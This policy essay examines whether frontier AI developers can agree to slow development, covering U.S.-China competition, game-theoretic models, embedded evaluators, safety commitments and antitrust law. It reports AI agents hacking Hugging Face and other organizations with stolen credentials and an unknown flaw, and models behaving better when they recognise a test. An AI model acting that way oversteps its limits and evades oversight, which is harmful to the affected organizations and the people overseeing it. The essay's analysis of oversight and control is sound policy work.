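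The argument against slowing down starts from the claim that China is close behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says that the United States is ahead but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Axios adds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. Both reports support the claim, but neither gives the lead in months. If each day of waiting shortened the lead by a day, a 90-day wait, the longest in Amodei's outline, would use up a quarter of a twelve-month lead or all of a three-month lead. Waiting that long with each new model would use up even a twelve-month lead after about four models. This is a worst case, because developers can keep working during the wait, though without using the new model.

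The argument also assumes that China wouldn't slow down too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Roussel and colleagues note that shortly afterwards Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

There is some evidence that the U.S. and Chinese governments are cooperating. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's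 foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

The White House gave no starting date for the US-China channel on AI incidents, and the two governments did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the AI dialogue now existed and the two countries were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

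None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel would probably deal with serious accidents, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. McGuire thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

The hotline also depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The Trump administration opposed such a requirement when Utah proposed one, so deregulation may hinder even a hotline.

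Another premise is that the United States would lose an important strategic advantage by slowing down. According to ABC News, Amodei replies that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little. He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent. Those treaties bound both sides, so his comparison supports a limit that China also accepts, but gives much weaker support to one that only American companies observe.

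*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint between the two countries, gives the China objection some support. In the model, a country that holds back alone is left exposed. Domestic pacing rules can even raise the risk to the world if they slow the leader late in the race, when its rival can catch up and systems are highly capable. The timing of a slowdown may therefore matter as much as its length.

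Finally, the argument depends on a Chinese lead being worse than the danger that a slowdown avoids. Roussel and colleagues model this choice as a game between two countries, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If the countries are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its maker as well as the rival. In some other cases, each country would pause if it trusted the other. In others, the leader pauses but the country behind races to overtake it.

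In the model, a laggard can overtake a cautious leader, which is what the China objection warns about, so the model doesn't refute the objection. It shows that the answer depends on how bad a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium currently looks limited but is growing as more people take the danger seriously. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute.

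*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also disputes the "if we don't build it, they will" argument and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. A high estimate would mean that the payoff of 3 for mutual racing in the two-developer game is too high. If that payoff were below 0, a developer would slow down when its rival raced, but it would still race when its rival slowed down, as long as the payoff for doing so remained 8.

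The China objection is therefore strongest against a long halt by American companies alone, especially if their lead is short. It is weaker against brief waits, and it barely applies to agreements to share threat data, which cause no delay.

### Holdouts

American companies may refuse to join an agreement too, and Meta is an obvious candidate. Some of its employees signed the petition for pacing, and the company itself signed the White House accord. But the accord, as Gan points out, sets no speed limit and no penalties, so Meta did not promise to slow down by signing it. Fudenberg and Koh name Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among the leaders who supported Amodei's call in September, but not Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta.

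A holdout that is far behind does little harm at first, but it gains on the members every month. The members would therefore probably want the right to speed up again if it came too close. That right would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would also let one outsider end it.

A pacing agreement can't recall copies of open-weight models that companies have already published. Axios reports fear among American labs and policymakers that open-weight models will push advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. Members of an agreement could then hold back their own models while anyone could download one almost as capable.

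In Gan's model, though, complete openness would solve the problem. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies release their work after a delay and keep some research private, so a lab can still get ahead. Foreign rivals can also read whatever the labs publish. Today's open-weight releases may therefore help trailing labs catch up without removing the leaders' reason to race.

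### What rivals can see

Companies can easily check a promise about releases, because they can see when a competitor puts a new model on sale. Training is much harder to observe. As Gan notes, capability research, safety research and customer service all use the same chips. A company could therefore quietly move computing power from customers to a forbidden training run. In Gan's model, a secret head start of three months would multiply the company's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.25.

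A penalty deters less when cheating is harder to detect. If the chance of catching a cheater falls from one in four to one in eight, the expected penalty from a fine of 10 falls from 2.5 to 1.25. In the two-developer game, racing is then again the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does.

Detection matters even without fines, because companies face the same rivals repeatedly. Racing can earn a company more in each round and still be a poor strategy overall. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe work moves a company forward 1.5 steps a round, compared with 1 for safe work, and always earns more in that round. But the risk builds up, and a company that is unlucky at the end loses everything it has earned.

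Rivals can also punish each other by racing. Suppose the two developers play the original game repeatedly, without fines, and each will race forever once it catches the other racing. Both value each round at 80 percent of the one before. A cheater gets 8 a round until its rival notices and 3 a round afterwards. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, the cheater's weighted average payoff per round is 8 − 5 × 0.8^k. This is 5.95 for four rounds and 6.36 for five, compared with 6 for keeping the agreement. The agreement therefore survives only if the rival notices within four rounds.

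Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for companies that develop models internally before releasing them. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if rivals find out about cheating soon enough. A longer delay lets the cheater build a lead that its rival can't erase by racing in response. When the danger is high enough, pacing can last no matter how long the delay is. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove the delay by tracking a company's internal progress.

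This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about one's rivals makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because firms in the newer model can punish cheating. An evaluator might get most of the benefit with less risk by telling rivals only whether a company has kept to the agreed limit, not how capable its unreleased models are.

*Agreements Have a Clock* finds that, as computing power grows, two rival countries may also have less time to act on each other's secret advances and so need more monitoring to deter them. That monitoring can eventually cost more than the two countries are willing to pay, so an agreement that worked at first can fail even though neither government has changed its mind about the danger.

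## What AI developers have promised and agreed so far

AI developers have made many public promises about safety since 2023, but no published agreement between them limits how fast they develop new models. These promises range from testing models before release to giving outsiders desks in their offices. To judge a promise, it helps to ask what the company must do, who checks, what happens if the company breaks its word, and what it has done so far.

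### Early commitments and how well companies kept them

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. These included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. Nobody had the job of checking compliance, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them, though the FTC can sue a company that deceives the public. The leading developers probably had to change little, because they already did much of what they promised.

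Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 against a detailed rubric for the eight commitments, using public evidence that each company had met them. The average score was a little over 50 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

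Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security measures in public. A company that scored zero may still protect its models, but outsiders, including rivals, had no way to tell whether those 11 companies had kept their promise.

Also in July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices. Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the members, though competitors, signed an agreement to share information about threats and about weaknesses in their models. The agreement is light, since no member has to hold back a model because of what it learns. Members keep much of what they share confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works.

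At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu, each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds. That would work much like a pacing agreement, except that each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had reached them.

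Twelve companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best practices in all 12 documents would have reached only 52 percent. The scores apply to the documents rather than the companies' conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework would do badly. But a vague framework is also hard to break, and rivals can't hold a company to it.

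In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each gave the other access through its developer API, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that two Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse.

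Both companies made a modest concession by letting a competitor look for embarrassing faults in their models. But they tested models already on sale, so no result could delay a release, and neither company saw how the other trained its models. Each chose its own tests and wrote its own report, and neither had to fix what the other found.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have safety policies that let them loosen their requirements if a competitor does. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause.

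There are two arguments for these clauses. A company protects few people by holding back a model that writes dangerous malware if another company has already released a similar one. The threat to follow a careless rival might also encourage that rival to be careful, as the threat to race does in the repeated game between two developers. But with five or six developers, the least careful one can release all the others from their promises.

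Anthropic loosened its policy further in February 2026 by dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic promised instead to publish risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals.

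The change makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to keep developing AI if it pauses, but the promise now applies mostly when Anthropic would lose little by keeping it. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the lead that its policy requires for a pause.

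In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, dismisses this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

### The Hugging Face incident and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI found that the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

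Other companies then disclosed break-ins by their own models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta and Google reported similar cases, Google only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's list of incidents. Most were tests that had gone wrong rather than deliberate attacks, and they did little damage. But they happened before the developers released the models or while they were running them in-house, where customers and regulators don't look.

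The incidents delayed OpenAI's work. In addition to its September pause in training, it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. OpenAI took both steps unilaterally. Rivals could see that the model hadn't been released, but they couldn't verify the pause in training.

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition wanted a wider slowdown. They may have taken some personal risk by signing, but their signatures do not commit their employers to anything.

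On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective." He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The estimate is his own, and he gave no calculation for it.

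In 2023, when a group of researchers and executives first called for a slowdown, Amodei thought it made little sense. The models of that time couldn't do much to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had little to learn from them about controlling dangerous AI. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He now argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time making models safer.

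He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Coordination between companies would need government support, including relief from antitrust law. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that evaluators give others a way to check what Anthropic does, and that the company did not commit to slowing down alone.

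Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would adopt evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right," but later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker idea than Amodei's, because the Hugging Face agents did their damage without a public release. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

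Only Altman's reply contained a specific promise, and it concerned access for evaluators rather than speed. None of the four men said he would slow down if the others did. The statements have nevertheless led to an antitrust lawsuit.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

Outside evaluators used to test models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it is paid to evaluate models, but the incident's timing supports it.

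Anthropic carried out much of its pledge within five weeks. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Negotiations had been difficult. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

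METR is so far the only evaluator with that much access to Anthropic. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The number of evaluators a company announces is therefore a poor measure of how closely anyone is watching it.

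OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's assessors. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work resembles consulting more than oversight.

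Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives some of the terms for this work, which differ from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge | Four months |
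| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | What the agreed questions require |
| Known limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Access rules set for each stage of the project |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, and Apollo may explain their effect |

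Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An employee who tells Apollo about a hidden problem may therefore give it a lead that it can't report, though disclosing OpenAI's refusal would at least alert readers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the four choices but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI presented the work as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz suspects that the company is retreating from the pledge to the weaker Accord commitments, though he allows that the pilot could be a step toward fuller access. The terms support his conclusion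 about the pledge, because they limit access to four months and to selected purposes, unlike an employee's access.

Nobody can fine either company for falling short of its commitments. The main sanction is that an evaluator who is denied access can say so publicly. That depends on the evaluator's independence, which is open to doubt because the companies choose who evaluates them. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism.

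METR has at least shown that it can publish awkward findings. WPXI reports that Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff, and that they estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that estimate, Anthropic was speeding up in the same year its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. METR also works with OpenAI, so if the two companies agreed on a limit, it would be well placed to tell each whether the other was keeping it, provided that both gave it enough access.

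### The White House Accord

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk. Microsoft and Amazon, which both joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

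Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, during both training and use. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator will check it from outside. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signers also promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Four of the six companies had reported such hacks since July.

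This arrangement is stronger than the 2023 one, mainly because it puts someone outside the company in charge of checking. But the signers did not choose a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and give it broad access while another hired an accounting firm to read its paperwork, and both would have kept their promises.

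The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it has no penalty for a company that breaks it. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Given what happened to Anthropic's government contracts in February, his displeasure may be a serious risk, but that depends on whether he cares about the subject at the time.

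Most of the accord covers things each company does by itself. The only joint commitment is to meet and "establish standards and best practices" for safety. Developers could use those meetings to work out a pacing agreement, though the text doesn't require them to discuss speed. The signers also accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law later.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun working with outside evaluators. Both companies had promised to do so more than two weeks before the accord was signed, so the idea did not come mainly from the accord, but the accord did extend a weaker version of it to Meta and Google.

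### The announcements of November 30

In the second of his pacing essays, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behavior matches what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and WPXI reports that he would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January.

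Six weeks matter when competitors are only a few months apart, but they are a small part of what Amodei asked for in September. If safety research needs an extra year or two, six weeks provide 6 to 12 percent of that time, and only at one company.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one, so outsiders can't confirm that the company delayed anything. The best evidence is Anthropic's October 26 filing for its stock offering, in which the company told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Because a false statement there could bring legal trouble, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The filing also shows that the company made the decision at least five weeks before the essay.

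It is hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. The company kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, and could use its chips for other work while it waited. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the essay, but they plainly didn't panic. According to a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could set it back more than a late start.

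Anthropic probably gave up more in an earlier decision, when it held its Mythos model back from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had likely used up a good part of a lead of several months. Anthropic acted alone, as OpenAI did when it paused in September and when it halted a release. So far, developers have made their largest sacrifices alone, while their agreements with one another have covered meetings, reports and audits. One reason may be that a company acting alone can stop when the sacrifice becomes too great.

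Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied enough to end its current delay. It would also decide for itself when to act on the broader statement in Amodei's essay that the company "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That statement sounds firmer than the policy Anthropic adopted in February, but it appears in an essay and includes no test for whether its condition has been met.

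In an announcement the same day, OpenAI proposed an agreement. Altman and Brockman want limits on superintelligence that would rise as safeguards and human capabilities improve. According to Anews, they also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and they asked other developers to commit to the same.

The plan builds on a November 22 essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki expects that AI could produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor the results. He therefore wants developers to promise not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until monitoring reaches a definite milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, according to International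 Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Perplexity has some advantages as a metric, since it gives a single number and developers already track it. OpenAI considers it the closest thing it has to a measure of "model IQ," according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The company published its own record over several years, even though competitors could learn from it. This was a small sacrifice, but everyone can see that OpenAI made it, which would not be true of a pause in training.

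But how well a model predicts text doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. After pretraining, developers improve models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can make a model better at hacking without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay under the limit while making its agents more capable. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, which might detect these improvements, but it hasn't decided which ones.

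Pachocki also did not say exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. Any company could accept such a limit in principle and then argue about the details until the limit had no effect.

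## When antitrust law forbids a safety agreement between competitors

Even if OpenAI's rivals accepted its proposed limit and settled every detail, their agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an antitrust statute from 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Read literally, that would outlaw most contracts. A baker who promises a shop fifty loaves, for example, restrains trade because he can't sell those loaves to anyone else. Courts therefore apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. In a case about a safety agreement, a court must decide whether the companies actually agreed and how strictly to judge the agreement. Depending on how strict the standard is, the court may also weigh the agreement's benefits against its harm.

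### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 doesn't apply to a company that slows down by itself, but competitors can make an agreement without talking to one another. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors and asked them to impose a minimum ticket price on cheaper cinemas. The letter named all eight, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same request. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough to infer an agreement.

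Similar behavior alone isn't enough to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court threw out a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for doing so. If several AI developers paused in the same month after the same alarming incident, their lawyers would cite *Twombly*. Plaintiffs would cite *Interstate Circuit* if the pause followed one developer's public invitation to the others.

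### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains in *Antitrust Law's Per Se Rule* (2026), on his blog The Monopoly Problem, that the challenger must show that the companies have enough market power to harm competition, and that their conduct does harm it or realistically threatens to. The harm can be higher prices or less innovation, and a pacing agreement is meant to reduce innovation. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, and the challenger can reply that a milder restraint would have achieved them.

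The per se rule spares the plaintiff most of this work. The plaintiff still has to prove that the agreement exists, but not that the companies have market power, and the court largely presumes the harm. Hovenkamp calls skipping the proof of market power an "enormous shortcut" because it is among the most difficult and expensive parts of a case. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the rule covers price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output. Output restrictions are included because companies that jointly make less of something can usually charge more for it.

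A restraint may escape the per se rule if it is ancillary, meaning that it supports a legitimate joint project. A naked restraint only reduces competition. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* gives the example of more than 50 chemical companies that share assessments and audits of their suppliers, which is cooperation between competitors but not a cartel. Two AI developers that build a monitoring tool together might be able to defend an agreement not to sell it until both have finished testing it. They would have a harder time defending a halt to all training as part of the same project, because they can build the tool while they train.

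### Why safety is a weak defense

The most important case for a pacing agreement is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

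The Court observed that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can cause serious harm, just as bad engineering can, and that an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the statute. If competition makes a product too dangerous, Congress can regulate the product, but the sellers can't agree among themselves to compete less.

This is awkward for AI developers because the best argument for a pacing agreement is that competition makes them careless. In Gan's race model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule that binds every lab. That result supports a joint slowdown as policy, but in court it closely resembles the engineers' defense. The developers would do better to argue that their agreement improves competition, for example by letting customers compare the safety of different models. That benefit counts under the rule of reason, but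 it is not the developers' main reason for the agreement, which is to prevent a catastrophe.

Good motives aren't much of a defense either. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers whom the city of Washington, D.C., paid to defend poor people stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. They argued that better pay would give their clients better representation. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected it as political expression.

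A pause might not cost AI developers money, though they might argue that it would to distinguish themselves from the lawyers, who wanted more money. Training runs are expensive, and companies that agreed to postpone them could keep charging for the models they already have. In the two-developer game, both developers are better off when they slow down together. Some of that gain could come from avoiding a disaster and some from avoiding the cost of competing, and a court would have trouble telling the two apart.

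### Safety standards and the carmakers

Competitors often write safety standards together. Courts usually judge these standards under the rule of reason and look closely at who wrote them. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private association whose electrical code many state and local governments adopt as law. A proposed change to the code would have let builders run wires through plastic pipe. Makers of steel pipe and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

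The steel companies argued that they had only been lobbying, which antitrust law generally protects when the target is the government. The Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to packing a private association's vote with recruits. It added that a standard can benefit competition if it rests on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result. If frontier developers chose a test that open-weight models could never pass, critics would ask whether safety experts or commercial staff had designed it.

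The legality of a standard also depends on how the members use it. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas industry association refused its seal of approval to a new burner. Some members were gas utilities, and the burner's maker alleged that they wouldn't supply gas for any burner without the seal. That refusal would make a burner useless even to customers who didn't care about the seal. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead.

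The antitrust case against American carmakers is the main historical reason to distrust cooperation in the name of safety. In the 1950s, the carmakers agreed to share patents on pollution controls without royalties, which appeared to serve the public because any company's invention could reduce pollution from every company's cars. In January 1969, the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of using the agreement to ensure that no company installed the controls before the others.

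According to the government, the companies had told California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices made by outside firms, which made exhaust controls mandatory on the 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment. They settled the antitrust case in the autumn of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so the government never had to prove its claims at trial.

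The carmakers allegedly delayed a safety technology. AI developers want to delay a dangerous one, which is an important difference, but their agreement could also delay safety work, even if its members described it as a safety measure. This would happen if they agreed on one method for monitoring their models and no member could adopt a better one until all were ready. A minimum standard that any member may exceed avoids this problem.

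### Who can sue and for how much

The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases under Section 1. A company can be fined up to $100 million and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years, though prosecutors normally save criminal charges for plain cartels. The FTC and state attorneys general can also act against anticompetitive agreements. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a federal decision not to enforce the law doesn't bind the states.

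Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, plus their lawyers' fees. If an illegal slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $19 for a year, ten million subscribers would lose $120 million, and the companies would owe them $360 million. A plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any member of the agreement, and a member that pays can't make the others reimburse it. Joining may therefore be riskier for small developers than for large ones.

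Private claims can also be much larger than government penalties. In Europe, where damages aren't tripled, regulators fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, a total of €260 million in 2020 for coordinating how they negotiated prices. By the middle of 2026, Mondaq reports, sellers were claiming more than €10 billion. These are claims rather than awards, but a company has to take them seriously long before a judge rules.

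Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue, so they could sue under the next administration over a pause that the current one tolerated. In the two-developer game, a legal cost of 1 was enough to make racing the better choice again. For a real company, the prospect of years of litigation could have the same effect, even if it expected to win.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate the danger, find ways to reduce it, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead finds that the antitrust risk depends on which version of the scheme the developers use.

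In the voluntary version, a developer whose rival's model has failed a test decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern under Section 1 because the developers haven't agreed to stop. It may also achieve little, because they still have an incentive to race.

A formal agreement would make the pause binding. If one developer's model turned out to be good at hacking, a second developer would have to pause work on a similar model, even if that model had not failed any test. A court could treat the agreement as a naked output restriction and apply the per se rule.

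Alaga and Schuett also suggest a mutual auditor, which would sign a separate contract with each developer, run the tests, and tell developers when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still delay another company's product. Plaintiffs could argue that the separate contracts form a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common partner. They would have to show that each developer signed because it understood the others would pause too. That might not be difficult, because a developer would have little reason to sign otherwise.

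The developers could reduce the antitrust risk by pausing only the model that failed its tests. Each company would then act on its own test results, and the auditor wouldn't have to tell any other company to stop. But a rival could keep working on a model with the same dangerous ability until that model failed its own tests.

Finally, a statute could require the pause, though Congress would have to pass it first. A company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

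Felstead notices that in these versions, binding commitments, notifications, verification and penalties all make a pause more likely to work, but each also gives a plaintiff evidence of an agreement. The developers could make the agreement harder to sue over by keeping it vague, but it would then be hard to enforce.

### Four kinds of cooperation

In a 2021 paper, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield surveyed ways for AI companies to cooperate and suggested how to design them to reduce conflict with competition law. The four examples below show how much the design matters. No court has ruled on any of them in a case about AI developers, so the assessments are inferences from the cases above.

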